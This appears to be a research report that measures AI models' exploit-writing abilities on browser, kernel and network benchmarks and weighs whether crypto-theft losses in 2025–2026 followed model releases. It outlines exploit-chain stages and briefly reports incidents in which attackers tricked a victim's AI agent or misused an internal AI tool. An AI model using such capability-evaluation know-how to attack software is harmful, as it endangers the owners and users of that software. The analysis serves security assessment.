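The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can move through a simulated network by carrying out a whole chain of attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. On a similar test by the security firm Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 37%. Newer models are therefore improving at more than the first step of an attack, but these tests don't measure whether a victim would pay a ransom.

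### Substitutes for a market price

Bug bounties, exploit brokers' price lists and estimates of victims' losses all attach dollars to flaws in ordinary software, but each prices something different.

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues used bounties, the sums paid for reporting flaws, to score eight agents on finding flaws, exploiting known ones and repairing them. OpenAI's Codex with the model o3 found five of the 40 flaws, worth $3,720. Codex with o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code each found two, worth $2,400 and $1,350. The flaws found by all eight agents totaled $9,700, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. The total rose to $18,705 when the researchers told the agents the general category of the flaw.

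The best agent at exploitation succeeded on 67.5% of the flaws, but Zhang and colleagues put no dollar figure on this task because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify. The dollar totals for finding and repairing flaws depend heavily on a few large bounties. The agent with the highest repair total fixed 36 of the 40 flaws, worth $14,422 in total, so it presumably missed the one with the $30,485 bounty. The study tested models from one period, which developers have since replaced, so it doesn't show a trend across releases.

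Exploit brokers buy working exploits for undisclosed flaws and resell them, often to governments. Their listed prices depend on how rare and reliable an exploit is, and how much a buyer wants secret access to a phone or browser. A government that pays for surveillance may value an exploit that a thief could hardly use. Prices could even fall as harm rises. If AI agents made browser exploits plentiful, brokers would pay less for each one, although more people could attack browsers.

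An estimate of victims' losses comes closest to measuring harm, but it depends on assumptions about much more than the exploit. Suppose a flaw affects a program on one million computers, 2% of them are still unpatched when attacks begin, attackers reach 1% of those, and each victim loses $50,000. Losses total $10 million. If 5% are still unpatched and attackers reach 2% of those, they total $50 million. The exploit is the same in both cases, so a rise in this estimate would not show that models had improved.

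### Browser flaws

ExploitBench contains 41 known V8 flaws. For each flaw, Lee and Brumley give the agent the patch and up to 300 turns, with one round of thinking and one action per turn. The browser engine's standard defences stay on. Each model gets three runs per flaw, and a capability counts if the model demonstrates it in at least one run.

The agent first has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw, which usually crashes the program. It then has to gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain damage, and escape the sandbox. At the top of the scale, it runs code of its choice.

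| Model | Triggers the flaw | Controls memory in the sandbox | Gets outside the sandbox | Runs its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |

Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41 flaws, because they also count runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley tested it in OpenAI's scaffold.

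The rate of progress depends on which outcome we count. Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the number of flaws the model triggered rose by about half, the number where it gained control inside the sandbox almost tripled, and the number where it ran its own code rose from zero to 18. An attacker who needs to run code gets nothing from a crash, so a model's value to that attacker can jump even when its skills improve gradually.

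Scores on the benchmark have since reached the maximum. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. The lower scores probably include credit for partial progress, because OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview, which exploited only about half of the flaws to run its own code. With or without partial credit, 100% should mean that Astra exploited every flaw to run its own code.

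OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it also built a set of 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Training data may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the newer set also gives credit only for running code, includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and may contain flaws that nobody can exploit fully. Astra's lead over its predecessor is larger on the new flaws than on the old ones, which is good evidence that its progress doesn't come mainly from recall.

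### A wider set of programs

ExploitGym has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

| Model | Exploited with defences off | Still exploited with defences on |
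|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

The second column matters more for harm, since real programs usually run with such defences. It also shows faster growth. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, successes rose 2.2-fold without defences and sevenfold with them, though the sevenfold rise started from only three successes. Defences stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's.

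Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may not have been tested under identical conditions, which slightly complicates the increase from 15 to 157. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention an extra instruction file for Mythos Preview. The file is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference. The choice of older model as the baseline matters more, because Mythos Preview exploited only about three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4.

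Counting only exploits of the intended flaw also leaves out some of the models' successes. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. When they did so without exploiting the intended flaw, they had often found an easier one nearby. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and the two models are almost level on this broader count.

The cost per exploited flaw also fell. GPT-5.4 cost an average of $25.43 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $34.55, but GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often. Dividing the total cost of all 898 tasks by the number of successes gives about $423 per exploited flaw for GPT-5.4 and $259 for GPT-5.5. The fall may not have continued with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's average cost per success on the firm's own challenges was about the same as GPT-5.5's or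 slightly higher.

In OpenAI's September figures, the share of flaws exploited was 22.0% for Opus 5, 28.4% for Mythos 5, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Mythos 5.1 and 42.4% for Astra. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17.5%, but it had a two-hour limit, while OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without one. It is therefore safer to compare those two, and Astra's rate is 1.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The benchmark doesn't have room for many more gains of that size. Its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. If the true limit is 65%, a perfect model would score about 1.5 times as high as Astra.

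### Why the growth rates don't match

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index in June 2026. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on the trend line would have reached the same score around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

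Epoch AI's scoring of SCONE-bench may exaggerate Mythos Preview's lead. The score is the share of contracts exploited, not a dollar amount. For most models, Epoch AI took that share from the full set of 405 contracts, but it gave Mythos Preview 100% because that model had exploited all 12 contracts in the 2026 edition. The two sets may differ in difficulty. Epoch AI names SCONE-bench as one of four benchmarks behind much of the jump, but the other three also showed large gains, so Mythos Preview would probably still be ahead of trend without SCONE-bench.

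The UK AI Security Institute instead measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The newest models then exceeded that trend.

| Measure | Unit | Reported pace |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | Simulated dollars | Doubles every 0.7 to 1.3 months |
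| ExploitGym | Flaws exploited | 15 to 157 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview |
| Epoch AI's index | Index points | Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend |
| UK AI Security Institute | Human working time | Doubles every 8 months, later every 4.7 |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that smart contract skills grow six times as fast as other cyber skills. Suppose that revenue did depend on task length in a fixed way. With doubling times of 0.7 and 4.7 months, each doubling of task length would go with 6.7 doublings of revenue:

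4.7 / 0.7 ≈ 6.7, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

A thief whose agent could handle two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks would then earn about 100 times as much. That could happen once, if the harder tasks included a contract like Truebit's, but not every time the task length doubled.

The ExploitGym results imply an even shorter doubling time if we use only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The models came out about two months apart, and the rise from 15 to 157 flaws is 3.4 doublings, or one every 0.6 months. At that rate, the count for Mythos Preview's successor would have passed 898, the total number of flaws in the test, within two months, which didn't happen. The count can double quickly while it is small, but its growth has to slow as it approaches that total.

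Epoch AI's index can't be converted into a doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. A score twice as high doesn't mean twice the ability. Only the order of the models and their distance from the trend can be compared with other measures. The evidence from ordinary software therefore supports the SCONE-bench finding that Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, but it doesn't confirm how fast the dollar amounts grew.

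### Finding flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the agent information about a flaw, so scores could rise even if models got no better at finding new ones. An attacker can skip the search by using a published flaw that some owners haven't patched, but has to find or buy a zero-day.

The evidence of progress in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used data-transfer library that is among the most heavily audited code in the world. The model also reported four problems that turned out to be false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools.

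Curl is a hard test because people and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. If they had removed nearly all the flaws, even a much better model would find few. The case is good evidence that Mythos Preview can't find serious flaws in every program, but it provides little evidence about code that nobody has checked carefully. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the same model to be as good as elite human researchers.

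The number of flaws reported by large software organisations also rose sharply during Project Glasswing. Epoch AI points out that spending on searches rose at the same time, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Irregular's results for a later pair of models fit this explanation, because GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found in the evaluation.

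BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests whether agents can both find and exploit vulnerabilities in 100 private websites and web services, without source code or hints. The best model, Claude Opus 5, fully solved 22, and some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Grok 4.7 solved 18 and Grok 4.6 solved 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol solved five, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. GPT-6 Sol also spent about half as long on each target, so it may have stopped too early.

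The ranking leaves out Mythos and Astra, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models search. BB Arena also sells practice targets for training AI models, which gives it a reason to publicise low scores. Price may matter more to thieves than the top score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of the targets for $33 in total, while Opus 5 cost $923.

OpenAI's tests are better evidence that the newest models can find valuable flaws. While working on the 20 recent V8 flaws, Astra discovered and exploited two zero-days. In separate expert assessments with its production safeguards off, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. OpenAI doesn't report what these searches cost or how many failed, so we can't calculate a break-even value as we can for the October 2025 scan.

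### A price for browser exploits

Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits a given V8 flaw in the version of the engine then in use. Lee and Brumley note that every flaw in ExploitBench qualifies for this reward. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 18 successes in the main test would be worth $180,000. The three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, which would leave roughly $155,000.

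No one could have collected that amount, because Google pays once per flaw and has since patched all of them. It also isn't an estimate of what a thief would earn, which would depend on whose browser was attacked.

The calculation also can't show value growing faster than the number of successes, because it prices each one at the same $10,000 bounty. Replacing the bounty with a broker's price of $1 million would multiply every model's score by 100 and leave the doubling time unchanged.

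On SCONE-bench, by contrast, more than half of the growth in 2025, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger amounts per contract. No benchmark for ordinary software measures an equivalent, since none lets an agent try to turn access into money. Results on these benchmarks suggest that the best models can exploit more flaws than before, including some behind standard defences, but they don't show whether each exploit brings in more money. There is therefore no sound basis for applying SCONE-bench's doubling time to the rest of software.

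## Whether recorded losses have followed the releases

Thieves took far more cryptocurrency in 2026 than in 2025, but a single theft accounts for the whole increase. On October 29, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). There is also good evidence that attacks have become much more frequent. Some investigators think AI is the reason, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

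### How the counts differ

Most figures for crypto theft come from private firms that trace stolen coins on public blockchains, and the firms count different things. Chainalysis counted just over $3.4 billion from January to early December 2025, in an analysis that Asia Times republished. That total includes thefts from individuals' personal wallets, though Chainalysis thinks it undercounts these. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) gives totals for all of 2025 of $3.35 billion from CertiK and $2.72 billion from the data site DefiLlama.

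Incident counts vary even more. Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025. TRM Labs, another tracing firm, counted only 83 hacks in the first half of that year, because it leaves out phishing and scams. The security firm Blockaid verified 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Defiant (2026). That implies Blockaid verified about 62 in all of 2025, fewer than TRM found in six months, so some of Blockaid's increase may come from better coverage.

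The firms also revise their totals. According to Batycka's *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* (2025), TRM first reported 75 hacks and $2.1 billion in losses for the first half of 2025. A year later, it reported 83 hacks and $2.3 billion for the same months. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate of all illicit crypto activity in 2023, a much broader category than theft, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. The newest figures in any of these series will probably rise.

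### Whether thefts rose in 2025

Press reports put the 2025 total slightly above that of 2024. TodayOnChain gives $3.41 billion against $3.38 billion, and ForkLog's *Losses from crypto hacks reached $3.4bn in 2025* (2025) gives $3.3 billion for 2024. Chainalysis's republished analysis has no total for 2024, but it does put thefts from personal wallets that year at $1.5 billion, or 44% of the total:

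$1.5 billion / 0.44 ≈ $3.4 billion

The comparison therefore agrees with the original but conflicts with an earlier statement by Chainalysis. In July 2025, the firm said that the $2.17 billion stolen from crypto services so far that year already exceeded the total for 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto criminals now pay 14x higher fees to evade detection, Chainalysis reports* (2025). Chainalysis probably added thefts from personal wallets to its 2024 total later, since Mariblock (2025) reports that the firm had just become able to track them.

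The nearly flat total hides two large changes in opposite directions:

| Stolen from | 2024 | 2025, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wallets | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Exchanges and other services | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Services, without the Bybit theft | $1.9 billion | $1.2 billion |

Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The amount stolen from services rose by about 40% that year, but without Bybit it would have fallen by more than a third. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) attributes roughly 59% of everything stolen that year to North Korean hackers, whom the FBI also blames for the Bybit theft. The models that Xiao and colleagues tested improved enormously over the same year, but the total amount stolen barely changed.

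### 2026 with and without the largest thefts

CertiK's counts allow a comparison by quarter:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Almost $1.7 billion | About $600 million |
| Second quarter | $803 million | About $820 million |
| Third quarter | $509 million | $1.26 billion |

The 2025 figures come from MEXC News' *Crypto Hack Losses Drop 37% in Q3 2025 as Code Exploits Fall* (2025). For 2026, Investimenti Magazine's *Cripto* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure and its 53.9% increase over the second quarter. The first-quarter figure is the nine-month total of $2.68 billion in Thanh Niên's *Thị trường tiền số thiệt hại 1,26 tỉ USD trong quý 3* (2026) minus the second and third quarters.

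Four thefts made up three quarters of the total for the third quarter of 2026. The exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million, the Liquid Network $319 million, Tectonic $120 million and owners of Coldcard wallets $112.7 million. Some of this money may come back. CertiK counted $273 million as frozen or returned in September alone, and the Liquid attacker was supposedly a white-hat hacker.

The latest monthly count, from the security firm PeckShield, is $268.8 million in 64 incidents for November. October's total was about $6.5 billion, but nearly all of it came from Binance, and without Binance it was roughly $180 million. Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* attributes about $133 million of the November total to an attack on the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, where the thieves moved ordinary money out of the bank's own account. PeckShield's count therefore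 includes at least one theft that a count limited to cryptocurrency might leave out.

Frances uses DefiLlama's data to compare the first ten months of each year. Losses more than tripled, but without Binance they were about 5% lower than in 2025. That comparison removes the largest theft from 2026 and leaves Bybit in 2025. Treating both years alike gives a different result:

| Thefts counted | 2025 | 2026 |
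|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama, January to October | $2.51 billion | $8.74 billion |
| Without the largest theft | $1.11 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Without the four largest | $0.70 billion | $1.38 billion |
| TRM Labs, January to June | $2.3 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Without the largest theft | $0.84 billion | $0.68 billion |

Excluding the top four thefts, losses over ten months roughly doubled. Incidents rose faster, from 120 to 325, so the average remaining theft got smaller. For the first half of the year, TRM still counted lower losses than in 2025, even excluding the largest theft of each period. Most of the increase must therefore have come after June, unless the two firms' coverage differs greatly.

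A rough calculation shows how little a half-year dollar total can reveal. If thefts happen independently, the standard error of their total is about the square root of the sum of their squares:

SE ≈ √(Σ xᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the amount taken in theft i. The two largest thefts in the first half of 2026 took $285 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from KelpDAO. Those two alone give that half-year's total a standard error of about $410 million. The Bybit theft alone gives the total for the first half of 2025 a standard error of about $1.46 billion. The fall from $2.3 billion to $0.97 billion therefore has a standard error of at least $1.5 billion, which is larger than the fall itself, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

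The number of hacks is much more reliable. TRM's count rose from 83 to 207, an increase of 124 with a standard error of about 17. Chance can't plausibly explain that increase, although changes in coverage might explain part of it.

### Code exploits and stolen keys

SCONE-bench and similar tests measure attacks on a contract's code, so only thefts of that kind can directly confirm the trend in the test results. In TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), 125 of the 207 hacks were smart contract exploits. That is one and a half times the number of hacks of all kinds that TRM counted in the first half of 2025, so code exploits must have become more common by TRM's count.

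Code exploits accounted for a small share of the losses. TRM attributes about 76% of the losses to compromised infrastructure and operations, mainly stolen keys, although these attacks made up only about 15% of incidents. All other attacks took at most $233 million. That total includes a few attacks that weren't code exploits, such as a $24 million theft by physical coercion, so the 125 code exploits took at most $209 million, or about $1.7 million each on average. The median hack of any kind took $219,000.

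Blockaid's figures are similar. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), attacks on code made up nearly four in five incidents, but the misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion stolen. Unchained (2026) reports that the 200 or so attacks outside the four largest took about $358 million in total.

Neither the Drift hack nor the KelpDAO hack was a smart contract exploit, as Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) points out. At Drift, the attackers spent months getting to know staff, then tricked the people who approve transactions into signing harmful ones. At KelpDAO, they took over servers that supplied data to the system that checks transfers between blockchains. SCONE-bench agents don't attempt attacks like these.

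Losses from code exploits were probably lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. CertiK counted $272 million in losses from code vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2025 alone, most of it presumably from the $223 million theft at Cetus, a decentralised exchange. In the third quarter of 2025 they fell to $78 million. If these losses had then grown about 600-fold in a year, as simulated revenue does when it doubles every 1.3 months, they would have reached $47 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CertiK counted $1.26 billion in crypto losses of all kinds that quarter.

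Losses from code vulnerabilities may still have risen by a smaller amount. Without Bitget and Coldcard, the third-quarter total is about $760 million, almost ten times the earlier figure for code vulnerabilities. Some of that $760 million surely came from stolen keys and deception, so any rise was at most tenfold.

The Bitget theft also doesn't fit clearly into either group. The attackers used a vulnerability in another company's security product to forge Bitget's internal credentials. They exploited ordinary software and caused a dollar loss, which the browser and operating system benchmarks don't measure. The theft alone was larger than anything agents have taken from SCONE-bench's post-cutoff contracts.

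Flaws in audited code account for an even smaller share of the losses. CoinGecko, a crypto data firm, examined 245 incidents from January 2025 to July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Platforms Lose $3.6 Billion to Hacks Despite Security Audits* (2026). Auditors had reviewed 147 of the affected projects, but flaws in the contracts they examined led to only $396 million in losses, about 11% of the $3.6 billion stolen.

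### Losses relative to the money at risk

Losses can rise simply because smart contracts hold more money. Chainalysis therefore compares thefts from decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on these contracts, with the value of users' deposits. Until 2023, losses and deposits rose and fell together. Deposits then recovered from less than $40 billion to about $119 billion in 2025 (MEXC, 2025), while losses stayed low.

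Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties for crypto projects, puts DeFi exploit losses at $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680.3 million in 2025. The figures appear in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), which mistakenly calls the last step a decline. The 2025 losses work out at:

$680 million / $119 billion ≈ 0.6% of deposits

DefiLlama counted about 70 DeFi exploits worth $746 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digital Money Box's *From DeFi to Defcon*. That is nearly 0.6% of the sector's roughly $130 billion in deposits, about the same share as was lost in all of 2025. The thefts from Drift and KelpDAO account for $588 million of the total in DefiLlama's data. The other exploits took about $158 million, or 0.12% of deposits, which is roughly 0.5% at an annual rate. Without those two thefts, the loss rate was about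 the same as in 2025, although DefiLlama and the firm that produced the 2025 figure may define a DeFi exploit differently.

Protos also cites an estimate by Pigi Finance that DeFi loses 3.37% of its assets to protocol exploits each year. At that rate, $119 billion in assets would lose $4 billion a year, more than Chainalysis counted for all crypto theft in 2025. The estimate uses five years of data and may mostly reflect the heavier losses of 2021 and 2022. It may also give small projects as much weight as large ones.

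Chainalysis says the low losses could be due to better security or to thieves moving to personal wallets and centralised exchanges. If thieves have moved, a loss rate for contracts alone would leave out the harm they now cause elsewhere.

### Losses outside crypto

Other loss records cover more kinds of crime but are harder to connect to exploits. The FBI's annual internet crime report adds up the losses that victims report to the bureau, so it misses those that go unreported. Its total also combines losses from break-ins through unpatched servers with a great deal of fraud, such as romance scams, that requires no software flaw.

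Firms that track ransomware count payments to the wallets of known gangs. Their totals omit payments to wallets they haven't linked to a gang, as well as victims' losses from downtime and repairs. If attacks double but only a third as many victims pay, total payments fall while the harm may rise.

Insurance claims include some of those other costs, but only for insured companies. Claims also change when an insurer sells more policies or raises deductibles. Any of these series could rise or fall after a model release for reasons unrelated to AI.

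### The case that AI has already raised losses

The strongest public claim of this kind concerns the two thefts of April 2026. Nick Carlsen, a TRM investigator and former FBI analyst, says in the Miami Herald's *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, that he highly suspects North Koreans used AI to engineer both. He points out that the methods were new for these groups. At Drift, for example, the attackers created a fake token and inflated its trading record so that the system would accept it as collateral.

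This is weak evidence because experienced criminals also invent new methods without AI, and no published log or recovered tool shows that an AI model was used. TRM Labs was more cautious in *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), which says its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers use AI for reconnaissance and social engineering. The Drift operation included months of in-person meetings between the hackers' representatives and Drift employees. People had to attend these meetings, though an AI model could have helped them prepare.

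More than half a dozen researchers told Bloomberg that detecting AI use isn't an exact science. They infer it from how sophisticated an attack was, how hard the target was to find, and the sudden rise in thefts. Using that rise as evidence that AI caused it would be circular. If thefts had risen because developers released thousands of carelessly written new contracts, anyone relying on that sign would still attribute the rise to AI.

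The increase in small thefts is better evidence. TRM's and Blockaid's figures show many more victims but little more money stolen, which is the pattern expected from cheaper searches for weaknesses. Protos reports that the increase seems concentrated in smaller and older contracts. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the audit firm Failsafe, says that AI has cut the time needed to find a weakness from months to days or even hours.

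Immunefi's head of security, Goncalo Magalhaes, makes a similar argument about cost in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). He says AI has made finding weaknesses cheap, while repairs still happen at human speed. But the company's chief executive, Mitchell Amador, has said that protocol security has improved dramatically and that "the industry is learning". The two views are compatible if attacks are becoming more common but less successful.

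Both also help to sell Immunefi's service. The company credits bug bounties with part of the fall in losses since 2022, and its platform paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026. Its totals for that half-year, 207 hacks and $972 million, are identical to TRM's, so they probably come from the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Staff at TRM and Failsafe see more attacks than almost anyone else, but both companies sell protection, so they also benefit from frightening explanations.

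### Other explanations for the increase

TRM's half-year report attributes the rise in incidents to a growing number of targets, as developers release thousands of new protocols, tokens and contracts. More targets would increase thefts even if thieves' tools stayed the same. But this growth probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the number of hacks rose 2.5-fold in a year and the number of worthwhile targets seems unlikely to have grown as fast.

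Detection may have improved too. Protos notes that AI tools help researchers spot suspicious transactions, so part of the increase may be small thefts that nobody would have noticed in 2024. Frances counts five thefts above $290 million in the first ten months of 2026 and one in all of 2025. Better detection can't explain that difference, because thefts that large were hard to miss in either year. But the counts are small, and better AI exploits of smart contracts don't explain the Binance, Drift or KelpDAO thefts.

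Cryptocurrency prices also affect losses measured in dollars. Bitcoin rose 40% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Thanh Niên. That can explain some of the quarter's rise in dollar losses, but not the rise in the number of incidents.

The largest thefts also continue a rise in North Korea's share of stolen crypto, which by TRM's count went from under 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2023 and 64% in 2025. Much of that increase happened before AI agents could exploit more than a few smart contracts.

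### Attacks with a documented AI role

Reports that mention AI describe very different roles for it:

| Incident | Role of AI | Stated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 | Attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | None |
| Drift and KelpDAO, April 2026 | Investigators suspect help with planning and design | $577 million |
| Bankr, May 2026 | Attackers tricked the victim's own AI agent | About $216,000 |
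| Binance, October 2026 | Attackers misused the victim's internal AI tool | $6.3 billion before recoveries |

The intrusions involving Claude are the clearest case of attackers using a leading model. Anthropic said the targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and that the intrusions succeeded against a small number of them. It did not name the targets or give a dollar figure for the losses.

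The Binance case shows how quickly such accounts can change. A day or two after the theft, analysts told The National and Khaleej Times (*Binance hack*, 2026) that there was no evidence of AI involvement. Binance published its own report on November 3. In that report, as described in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers posed as recruiters and got an employee to download a malicious coding assignment. They then used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

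AI was therefore part of the attack, but as a company tool with access to other people's machines. Nothing in Binance's description of the attack suggests that a newer model found a flaw that an older one would have missed. Counting every loss in the table as "AI-related" would give a total of about $6.9 billion. Over 90% of that would come from Binance, and almost none of it would reflect what SCONE-bench measures.

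The amount is also a gross figure. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replaced 98% of the affected assets, largely with its own money. The replacement protected customers but shifted the remaining loss to the company.

The Khaleej Times article quotes an estimate that one in four malicious breaches is now AI-enabled. Carsten Menke of the bank Julius Baer attributes it to industry sources without explaining what counts as AI-enabled. If using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email counts, the share could reach 100% without any increase in losses. The effect on losses depends on how many of those breaches would have failed without AI.

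Espionage often leaves no recorded loss because nobody sells the stolen material on an open market. A company whose engine design is stolen may lose sales to a competitor five years later, but it can't easily tell how many of them it lost because of the theft. A government ministry may not lose any sales. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and some never discover the intrusion.

Disruption has measurable costs, but they are spread among many people. If an attack closes a port for two days, the port, the shipping lines and the shops waiting for deliveries all lose money, and no single record includes all of their losses. Even in crypto, the amount stolen can be smaller than the cost of the disruption. After the KelpDAO theft, depositors withdrew about $9 billion in two days from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder what they stole. Most of that $9 billion was not lost,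 but the withdrawals left the service needing a rescue, and TRM's $292 million figure does not include that damage.

### What attribution would take

Incident reports would have to record how the attackers used AI, at which step, and what they could have done without it. Binance's report gives some of this information for one theft. Stolen cryptocurrency looks the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the exploit, so better evidence would usually have to come from the attackers' computers or the AI company's logs, as in Anthropic's 2025 case.

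Several firms publish monthly counts of thefts, which would show whether thefts increased when a model became available. Blockaid counted 18 incidents in January 2026 and 57 in June, and TRM describes the rise over those months as steady. A steady rise doesn't link the thefts to any particular model, but it doesn't rule out a link either, since thefts would also rise steadily if criminals adopted new tools gradually.

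The releases are too close together for a simple comparison of losses before and after each one. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in February, April, June, July and September 2026, so almost every month falls shortly after one release and before another. The dates can also mislead. DeFi exploits nearly doubled in April, the month Mythos Preview came out, but Anthropic had restricted access to the model and there was no evidence that the hackers had used it.

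A comparison group would help to separate AI from coin prices and other changes that affect all thefts. It would consist of targets that AI models hardly help to attack. Suppose thefts from contracts with published source code rise from 20 to 60 a month, while thefts from contracts whose code is hard for models to read rise from 5 to 10. If the first group had merely doubled like the second, it would have reached 40:

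Excess thefts = 60 − 20 × (10 / 5) = 20 a month

AI might explain those 20 thefts if nothing else had changed for only one of the groups. The estimate would be too low if models also helped with the unpublished code, and too high if developers had released many more open contracts in the same months.

Some of the data for this comparison exists, since about a fifth of the attacks in CyberChainBench's collection hit contracts without published source code. Thefts by physical coercion could also serve as a comparison group, because AI does little to help someone threaten a person for their coins, but TRM's half-year report singles out only one such theft. Thefts using stolen keys would make a poor comparison group because AI can help write the phishing messages that obtain the keys.

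Researchers would also do better to compare the number of thefts than the dollars stolen. The difference between 60 thefts in one month and 20 in another is about four and a half standard errors, whereas a single theft as large as the one from Binance would dominate a comparison of dollar totals.

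## How restricted access and repairs change the loss

A new model can increase thefts only if thieves can use it before software owners repair the flaws it finds. AI companies therefore try to keep their strongest models away from thieves for a while, to give owners time to make those repairs.

How much this head start helps depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose that defenders get a model H months before thieves do and that owners fix half of the remaining repairable flaws every h months, but that a share f of the flaws is in software nobody can change. The share still open when thieves get the model is:

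Open = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−H/h)

| Head start (H) | Time to fix half (h) | Unchangeable share (f) | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 0% | 25% |
| 7 months | 2 months | 0% | 9% |
| 4 months | 8 months | 0% | 71% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 50% | 63% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a head start does little good if repairs are slow or impossible.

### Staged releases

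In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Cheng and colleagues say they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

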